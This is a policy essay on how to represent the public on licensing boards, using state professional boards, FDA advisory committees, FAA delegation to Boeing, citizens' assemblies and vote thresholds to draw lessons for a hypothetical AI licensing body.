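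Governors appoint many board members. In dozens of states, they must pick the industry members from lists that professional associations supply, according to Pacific Legal Foundation. A governor can fill a public seat with a friend of the profession, or leave it empty with little complaint. Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* found at least 27 boards or councils breaking a 1975 law that requires public members, including 11 that had none. Some states don't prohibit a public seat from going to the owner of a cosmetology school, who would gain students if training requirements grew longer.

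An ineffective public member could do some harm by making a board look more independent than it is. *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), a study of legal and medical boards in three states, concluded that citizen members might improve public acceptance of the boards, but called them a "cosmetic change" that would not necessarily serve the public interest.

### The case for expert majorities

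Professions have a serious argument for keeping control of their boards. CLARB's *Boards That Work*, a white paper supporting the boards, argues that professionals should never become a minority on them. The paper represents engineers, surveyors, architects, landscape architects and accountants, whose boards oversee more than three million people. It argues that only an expert could decide whether a building design is safe in an earthquake zone, or whether an auditor applied the right standards to a pension fund. It also calls for several specialists on each board, because a structural engineer may know little about machinery.

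ARPL, the professions' coalition, adds that replacing experts with public members could cause a board to overlook details that matter for safety. A board without that expertise might also depend more on whoever explains the case to it, which could be the accused engineer's lawyer. The Arizona Auditor General's *A Special Study of The Health Regulatory System* (1995) looked at alternatives for 23 health professions and recommended improvements that would keep the existing boards' strengths.

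The argument supports relying on experts for technical findings more than it supports giving them most of the votes. Judges rely on testimony from engineers when deciding cases about collapsed bridges, and a board with a public majority could do the same. The white paper itself accepts that a central agency can decide which complaints deserve an investigation. This gives the agency significant power over discipline, because a board can't punish an engineer whose case it never sees.

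The paper also raises the concern that a single landscape architect on a combined board has too much responsibility for representing a whole profession. It praises a seven-member board with four architects, two landscape architects and a quorum rule that requires every profession to take part. That board has one public member, and the same concern seems to apply to one person representing everyone who uses a building.

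According to the paper, these boards handled more than 1,000 enforcement cases in 2023, or roughly one for every 3,000 professionals. That could mean that engineers and accountants behave well or that their boards rarely look for misconduct.

### Arizona's public majorities

In January 2020, Governor Doug Ducey complained that Arizona's licensing boards had "too many insiders and industry good ol' boys." A bill to put professionals in the minority on the boards passed a Senate committee the next month. Associated Press (2020) reported that engineers strongly opposed it, and one predicted that public safety would decrease substantially. Several land surveyors supported the bill because they thought their board played favorites.

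Legislators dropped the accountancy board from the bill before it passed, as the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1274* records. The governor approved the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1274* (2020) in June, and it changed five boards:

| Board | Public seats before | Public seats after |
|---|---|---|
| Technical registration (engineers, architects and others) | 1 of 9 | 6 of 11 |
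| Barbers | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cosmetology | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Funeral directors and embalmers | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Massage therapy | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Sitting members could finish their terms, so the new majorities arrived gradually. The law also required that public members of the cosmetology board had never worked in the industry, and that those on the funeral board had not held a license for at least five years.

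Eight of the nine members of the engineers' board came from professions it regulated, though no single profession had a majority. In *2020 Bills Affecting Professional Practice in Arizona* (2020), the law firm Clark Hill objected that the lack of a single-profession majority made the board nothing like North Carolina's dental board.

The engineers' board nearly expired four years later. Every Arizona board expires unless the legislature renews it, and some Republican senators thought this one was too heavy-handed and suggested that customers could rely on online reviews. Legislators renewed it on June 14, 2024, about two weeks before the deadline, but limited complaints generally to people who had a contract with the professional or were harmed by the misconduct. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Arizona Board of Technical Registration Sunset Debacle* adds that one member of the Senate committee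 was married to a home inspector whom the board had reprimanded that January. The article was written by an engineer who wants strong licensing, but the episode fits poorly with the fear that a public majority would be too soft. It also shows that people who dislike a board's decisions can get the legislature to change the board's powers instead of its members.

The Arizona Legislature's *HB 2812* (2024) would have cut the board's public members from six to three, but the board still had six that summer. The next year, a bill proposed public majorities on 20 health boards. It would have given the medical board seven public members and five doctors, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1235*. The House version dealt instead with vacancies and a new oversight council, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1235*. The House rejected the bill 43 to 14 in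 May 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *health profession regulatory boards; membership* (2025). The vote is therefore weak evidence of what legislators thought of public majorities.

### A consumer vote at the FDA

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult products. Many of its drug committees include a consumer representative who votes and an industry representative who may join the discussion but not vote. The committee can hear from industry why a test is impractical without giving a drug company a vote. On the FDA's medical device panels, neither representative votes.

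Consumer representatives on the drug committees must have technical qualifications, and consumer organizations help choose them. These rules partly fix two weaknesses of public seats on state boards, since the representative can follow the evidence and has some connection to a constituency. But she has one vote out of perhaps a dozen, and most of the other members are doctors and scientists.

The FDA can also reject the whole committee's advice. In November 2020, a committee considered whether one clinical trial could serve as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. The public at least knew the agency had overruled its advisers, because the meeting and the vote were open.

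Financial ties to companies appear to affect vote counts on these committees more than outcomes. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Excluding members with declared conflicts of interest would usually have made the vote less favorable to the drug under discussion, but would never have changed which side won. In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would keep employees of the companies it regulates off its committees wherever the law allowed.

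### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

In October 2018 and March 2019, software on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the plane's nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. Boeing had given different officials separate pieces of information about it. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were working for the FAA.

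In 2020, the House Transportation Committee's investigators reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, while safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

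A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was generally effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than end it. The agency could hardly have hired enough engineers to check every part itself, and delegation had coincided with decades of increasingly safe flying. Congress kept delegation in a law passed that December, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the checks and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

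### What carries over to AI

The lessons about empty seats and quorums should apply to AI almost unchanged, because they aren't specific to dentistry. Even if a law gave the public five of nine seats on an AI board, industry members would have a majority whenever two public members were missing.

The studies of discipline are less useful. Medical boards judge thousands of doctors, so researchers can detect small changes in how often the boards discipline them. An AI board might make a dozen major decisions a year, so it would take decades to learn whether public members made a difference.

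Industry members of an AI licensing board would also have different motives from dentists on a dental board, who gain when a teeth-whitening kiosk closes. An OpenAI engineer judging an Anthropic model might gain from delaying it, but she would know that her own company's next model would face the same test. She could be too harsh or too lenient, and outsiders would find it hard to predict which.

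The white paper's argument for experts depends partly on settled standards, such as the rules for earthquake-resistant buildings, and AI still has few of these. Experts on an AI board would therefore often have to judge how serious a harm is, the kind of question that divided the Virginia board.

The FAA's experience is the closest match, because most AI proposals would also have developers run many of the tests. The secret repeat tests in *Certified Safe* could catch a false result but not an alarming one that the company never submitted. Requiring companies to hand over the results of every safety test, including failed and unofficial ones, would help more, provided agency staff had time to read them.

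The medical boards and the FAA both suggest that having enough staff matters at least as much as who sits on the board. Medical boards with more employees disciplined more doctors, and the FAA's small office could not keep up with Boeing. An AI board with a public majority but only a handful of engineers would rely mostly on the developer's own account of its model.

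## Ways to represent the public in licensing decisions

An AI licensing body would have to decide whose interests its public members should serve, because users, workers and people in other countries can want different things from the same model. Polls show strong support for independent oversight of AI but less agreement on who should provide it. Other fields bring outsiders into licensing decisions in several ways, from paid advocates to lawsuits, and each has a known weakness. AI companies have asked groups of about a thousand people how their models should behave, but kept the final decision for themselves. On a board, the number of votes needed for a decision can matter as much as who the members are.

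### Who counts as the public

Suppose a developer applies for a license to release a model that gives good medical advice in 60 languages, translates contracts as well as a junior translator, and finds security flaws in software. People who plan to use it would want it released soon and with few restrictions. Translators might prefer a delay so they have time to retrain. Hospitals that criminals could attack with the model's help would want strict safeguards, although these would also make the model refuse some harmless questions. Citizens who never use the model may still care about its effect on elections.

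Patients in countries with few doctors might gain more from an AI's medical advice than anyone in the United States, but they can't vote for the U.S. officials who would license it. Nobody can consult people who are not yet born, though they would have to live with any irreversible mistake. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who speaks for them. The commissioner can advise public bodies and review their work, but can't overrule them.

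One person can belong to several of these groups. A translator who fears for her job may also ask the model about her child's rash. If a law reserves a seat for "the public", the person who holds it has to choose among these interests. Reserving separate seats for workers, consumers and other groups would be clearer.

Independent experts don't automatically represent the public. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People with high incomes, a lot of education, and managerial or professional jobs still favored safety over innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Most AI professors fit that description. A board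 of professors might therefore accept more risk than the public would, even if none had worked for an AI company.

### Whom people want in charge

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 American adults. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 16% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. About 43% thought the rules companies had proposed for themselves would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would make developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

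People don't have much confidence in politicians either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well and 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, according to *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Trust in a government regulator may therefore depend on who is president, which is an argument for forms of representation that are independent of the presidency.

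In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above." More than half of those who picked an institution chose a partnership, either between government and business or among several countries. This is only indirect evidence about licensing, because running a powerful model is a different job from deciding who may release one.

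Opinion also varies between countries. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% in Britain supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred government control to company control by only about 3 percentage points on average, and Brazilians slightly preferred company control. Respondents in most of the countries wanted international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. A licensing body that followed American opinion could disappoint people elsewhere who use the same models.

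*Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge a particular proposal. Few respondents have had reason to think about how a licensing board would vote.

### Seats that outside groups fill

Public members of most state boards have no constituency, but a law could give them one. It could name the kinds of groups that qualify, such as unions or patients' associations, and let those groups elect a member, brief her and replace her at the end of her term.

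Under German law, workers and their unions elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, and the board appoints the company's top managers. The worker members see confidential papers and can argue with the shareholders' members before a decision. But the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote in a tie, so the workers can still lose every contested decision.

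For AI, the groups are hard to choose. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the translators and illustrators whom AI affects most are often self-employed. A union also couldn't appoint a federal official who grants licenses. It could only suggest names to the president, who might ignore them.

### A third party with the regulator's information

Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a more ambitious role for outside groups in *Tripartism*, first published in 1991. They started from a dilemma. An inspector who knows a company well can let it fix a small problem quickly instead of taking it to court, saving both sides time. But the company can also win over a familiar inspector more easily. Agencies can rotate their inspectors or limit their discretion, but these measures also reduce useful cooperation.

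Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the cooperation between regulator and company but add a public interest group to oversee it. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the two, and the same right as the regulator to bring a case. Suppose an AI developer reports that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, and the regulator gives it six months to fix the problem. A parents' group with these rights could read the test results and argue for a six-week deadline. The regulator would also know, before making a deal with the developer, that the group could prosecute if it found the deal indefensible.

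They also concluded that some regulatory capture is desirable. If the developer had itself reported the problem and could fix the chatbot in a week, leniency might protect children better than a two-year lawsuit. A sensible parents' group would accept leniency in cases like this and oppose it when it didn't protect children better.

The US Clean Water Act lets the public help enforce permits. Companies with permits to discharge waste into rivers must report what they release, and the public can read the reports. People who use the river can sue a company for breaking its permit if they give 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting it diligently. If they win, a court can make the company pay their legal costs. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests going further where governments lack resources, by paying private groups a fee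 for successful prosecutions.

Giving a public interest group a role in licensing raises the question of who watches the group. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's work, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite's own answer was to let other groups compete for the role. This might work for AI, which has many rival advocacy groups, though a group that feared losing its place might bring dramatic cases to attract attention.

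Compliance is also simpler to check for river pollution than for an AI model, because anyone who can read a pollution permit can compare the permitted amount of mercury with the reported amount. A small charity could prove that a developer had broken an AI license only if the license set similarly specific conditions, such as a maximum failure rate on a named test.

### Paying people to argue the public's case

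Outside groups need money as well as rights. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity and telephone companies, deals with this in two ways.

One way to represent the public is through a permanent advocate. California's Public Advocates Office is part of the state's Public Utilities Commission but argues before it on behalf of customers. When an electric company asks to raise its rates, the office's engineers and accountants examine the company's records and recommend a smaller increase if they think the request is too large. State law requires the office to seek the lowest rates consistent with safe and reliable service. An AI advocate could similarly employ a few testers, demand a developer's data, and argue against granting a license.

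However, an AI advocate would not have a goal as simple as lowering bills. In the medical example, users would want the advocate to support a quick release, while the hospital would want a delay. The law could give the advocate specific clients, such as children or workers, and let developers speak for users who want a quick release. Politicians would still control the office. In California, the governor appoints its director, and a hostile governor could appoint someone who rarely objects.

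In California, private groups that take part in the commission's cases, called intervenors, can also get their costs reimbursed. A group has to show that it would otherwise struggle to afford the case. It pays for its own lawyers and experts first, then asks the commission after the decision to reimburse its reasonable costs. If the commission agrees that the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, the utility pays and generally recovers the money from its customers.

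Suppose a parents' group spent $60,000 on a psychologist and a software tester to examine a chatbot, and the licensing body adopted one of its recommendations. Under California's system, the group could get much of that money back. But it would need the $60,000 up front, and it might get nothing back if the licensing body rejected all its recommendations. The licensing body would also be judging the usefulness of its own critics. Paying part of the cost in advance from license fees would help with both problems, though some of the money would go to groups with nothing useful to add.

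### Comments and published reasons

US federal agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone, respond to the important ones, and explain the final version. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Outsiders can therefore take part with little effort or expense, and a good argument has some force even when it comes from someone without a seat on the deciding body.

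The number of comments is a poor guide to what the public thinks. In 2017, the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules against internet providers favoring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, and a single college student had submitted 7.7 million against it. AI makes convincing fakes easier to write, so a licensing body should ask whether a comment contains new evidence rather than count how many people agree with it.

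These procedures mostly cover general rules, and individual licenses often have their own. A licensing law would have to specify whether outsiders could comment on a particular model and what information they would be given. The licensing body could publish a summary that lists each test and its result but omits dangerous details. It could publish its reasons with its decision, including why it rejected the main objections.

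A book from the Tobin Project, an American research organization, on preventing regulatory capture also suggests involving state officials in comments on federal rules. A state attorney general who has received 500 complaints about a chatbot could give a federal licensing body evidence that no single parent has.

### Challenging a license in court

The right to object is more useful if a court can enforce it. In 1964, the United Church of Christ and Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, asked the FCC not to renew the license of WLBT, a local television station, because it gave viewers a racist and one-sided picture of civil rights. The FCC replied that viewers had no legal right to take part in the renewal decision, and renewed the license for a year. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that responsible representatives of the audience could take part. The FCC then held a hearing and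 renewed the license again. In 1969 the court threw out that renewal, and the station's owner eventually lost the license.

Viewers with no seat or vote on the licensing body overturned one of its decisions, but it took them five years. An AI model could be obsolete long before such a case ended. A court could order the developer to suspend the model in the meantime, but then a weak lawsuit could keep a useful product off the market for months.

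Federal courts also hear only people who can show a real injury or a fairly immediate threat of one. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who opposed the FDA's rules on an abortion drug, because they did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the rules injured them. This requirement could make the largest dangers from AI the hardest to bring to court. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot would probably have a good chance of a hearing, but someone who feared that a model might help start a pandemic would find it much harder to get one, since the pandemic hasn't happened.

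### Citizens drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly works more like a jury. The organizers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Over several days or weekends, the members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Companies can't lobby the members beforehand because nobody knows who they will be.

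Ireland has the best-known example of a citizens' assembly. Its 99 citizens and a judge recommended liberal abortion laws in 2017, and voters approved the necessary constitutional change by 66% to 34% the next year. France's experience was more disappointing. A convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he rejected some and weakened others.

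In November 2025, a citizens' assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI and digital technology, as reported in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI in Britain.

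The most ambitious plan is for a global assembly to set the pace of AI development. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that frontier AI development should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that neither companies nor countries will slow down unless they trust their rivals to do the same. Both companies have promised independent evaluators access to their systems. But Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators could reassure a competitor or a foreign government if the company engages them and sets the risk limits they apply. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible, although Washington and Beijing could ignore it.

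A citizens' assembly suits some licensing questions much better than others. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post by an admirer of assemblies, argues that one must ask where they work particularly well, rather than rely on a general belief in public deliberation. Forty people could reasonably spend four weekends on how much risk to children is acceptable, or whether a licensing body should consider lost jobs. They couldn't review every new model, and they would have to rely on experts to judge whether a safeguard works. Whoever chose those experts would have considerable influence over the result.

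### What happened when AI companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could also add their own statements. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275, and kept the most widely accepted of these.

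The researchers measured acceptance in a way that protects minorities. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Although 78.5% of all voters agree with it, its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it would fail to reach the cutoff of about 0.72.

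The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine measures, including those for disability and race. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial models.

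This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model worse. But the researchers made many choices. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote the first 21 statements themselves, and reworded the winning statements. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a change to the constitution couldn't give the model that ability. Someone licensing the whole product could have discussed whether the model should have that ability.

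Two years later, OpenAI ran a more international trial, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts (*Collective alignment*, 2025). An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, and the people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

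A company is entitled to reject advice about its own product, and OpenAI had reasons for caution that people judging single answers might not consider, such as the risk of mass manipulation. But neither trial covered whether a company should release a model at all. A licensing body could use the same methods to draft its standards, and a law could require it to publish its reason whenever it rejected a proposal that passed.

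### Counting votes on a board of 11

Suppose a licensing board has four industry members, four technical experts and three public members, and decides by a simple majority of six votes. To win a vote, the industry members need the support of two experts, while the public members need three.

If the industry members all want to license a model, the public members all oppose it, and each of the four experts is equally likely to vote either way, the board would grant the license about 69% of the time. This is because at least two experts side with industry in 11 of the 16 ways they could vote.

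Under a two-thirds rule, a decision needs eight of the 11 votes. If granting a license takes eight, the industry members need all four experts, which happens in one case out of 16, or about 6% of the time. Any four members, such as the public members and one expert, could stop a license. The four industry members could also stop a competitor from getting one.

If restricting a model takes eight of the board's 11 votes instead, the four industry members can block any restriction on their own, because the three public members and four experts have only seven votes. The industry would have this veto even though the board looks balanced, with most of its members from outside the industry.

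Conflict-of-interest rules can strengthen or remove that veto, depending on how the law counts members who sit out. This is what happens when the board votes on a restriction:

| Who sits out | If it needs two-thirds of all 11 members | If it needs two-thirds of those voting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 votes, and four industry members can block it | 8 votes, and four industry members can block it |
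| One industry member | 8 votes, and the other three can still block it | 7 votes, and the other three can't block it alone |
| All four industry members | 8 votes, which is impossible with seven voters | 5 votes, and the three public members can block it |

When the law bases the number of votes needed on all 11 members, a member who sits out has the same effect as one who votes no. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could therefore help the companies it was meant to restrain.

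The default outcome matters for the same reason. If the board can't reach eight votes or misses its deadline, the rules must either allow the developer to release the model or block the release. A divided, absent or understaffed board therefore helps the developer if the default is to allow release, and its opponents if the default is to block it. Which default better protects the public depends on the model. A month's delay is reasonable for a model that might help make a pathogen, but delaying a slightly better spreadsheet assistant protects nobody.

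### A two-thirds rule in the Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, uses a two-thirds rule against restrictions. The institute is a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. Its bill would license companies whose AI diagnoses or treats patients, rather than developers of frontier models.

A state official, the division director, would grant the licenses, and a nine-member board would advise the director. Four members would be licensed health care workers, four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety, and one would represent the public. The governor would appoint all nine and could dismiss any of them without needing a reason.

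On most matters the director could ignore the board. But a rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do, or created a significant new barrier to entering the market, would need approval from two-thirds of the voting members (six of nine). The director would also have to show in writing that substantial evidence of a risk to patients supported the rule, and that a less restrictive rule would not work. A rule that loosened restrictions would need neither the board's approval nor those findings.

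Any four members could therefore block a new safety rule, including the health care workers or the four experts. The bill doesn't bar those experts from working for companies that sell medical AI, and it has no recusal rule for board members. The public member's vote would decide the outcome only if exactly five of the other eight members supported the rule.

Five members are enough to hold a meeting, but a restriction needs six votes, so a restriction would fail at a five-member meeting even if everyone there supported it. The same five members could take most other official actions by a vote of three to two.

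The default also favors release. The director would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if it needed a full ethics review. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional license for up to 90 days, provided it swore under penalty of perjury that it met the minimum requirements. An agency with too few staff would license some products before it had finished checking them.

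The institute reasonably wants to stop doctors from using the board to keep out cheaper competition, as North Carolina's dentists did with teeth whiteners, and it points out that patients already suffer from long waits and a shortage of specialists. The bill also has real protections, including malpractice insurance, a ban on advertising during care, and a patient's right to know that an AI is treating them. But the two-thirds requirement would block a genuine safety rule as easily as a protectionist one. Requiring the written findings without the two-thirds vote would address protectionism more directly, because a court could check whether the evidence of a danger was real.

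### The price of more representation

Public participation would slow licensing decisions. If each model's 30-day review were followed by a 30-day comment period and 15 days for the licensing body to respond, the process would take 75 days, about a quarter of the ten-month lead that some developers have over their competitors. People waiting for a useful product would lose that time as well. There would be much less delay if the public participated mainly in setting the general standards, which the body might revise once a year, and outsiders could ask for a review of a particular model when they had new evidence about it.

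Secrecy is a harder problem, because a licensing body can't release instructions for attacking a power station for public comment. The US court that approves surveillance of foreign spies offers one possible compromise. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside lawyers, eligible for security clearances, whom it can call on to argue for privacy and civil liberties in secret cases. A public advocate with a clearance could play a similar role in AI licensing. But the judges mostly decide when to call these lawyers, so an AI law would do better to let the advocate see every file. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns against overcorrecting for the influence of intelligence agencies. A body that avoided all security questions might leave a dangerous ability unexamined until an adversary found it.

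Finally, organized groups can capture public seats just as companies can capture a whole board. A union might use its seat to delay any model that competes with its members. A safety group that depends on one rich donor might adopt the donor's priorities, and an AI company could pay for a friendly "consumer" group. Requiring groups to disclose their donors would expose the most obvious cases. Dividing the public seats among groups with different interests would help more, since a union, a patients' association and a parents' group would seldom all want the same favor. But these groups would also often disagree, which would make it easier for a united industry to outvote them.
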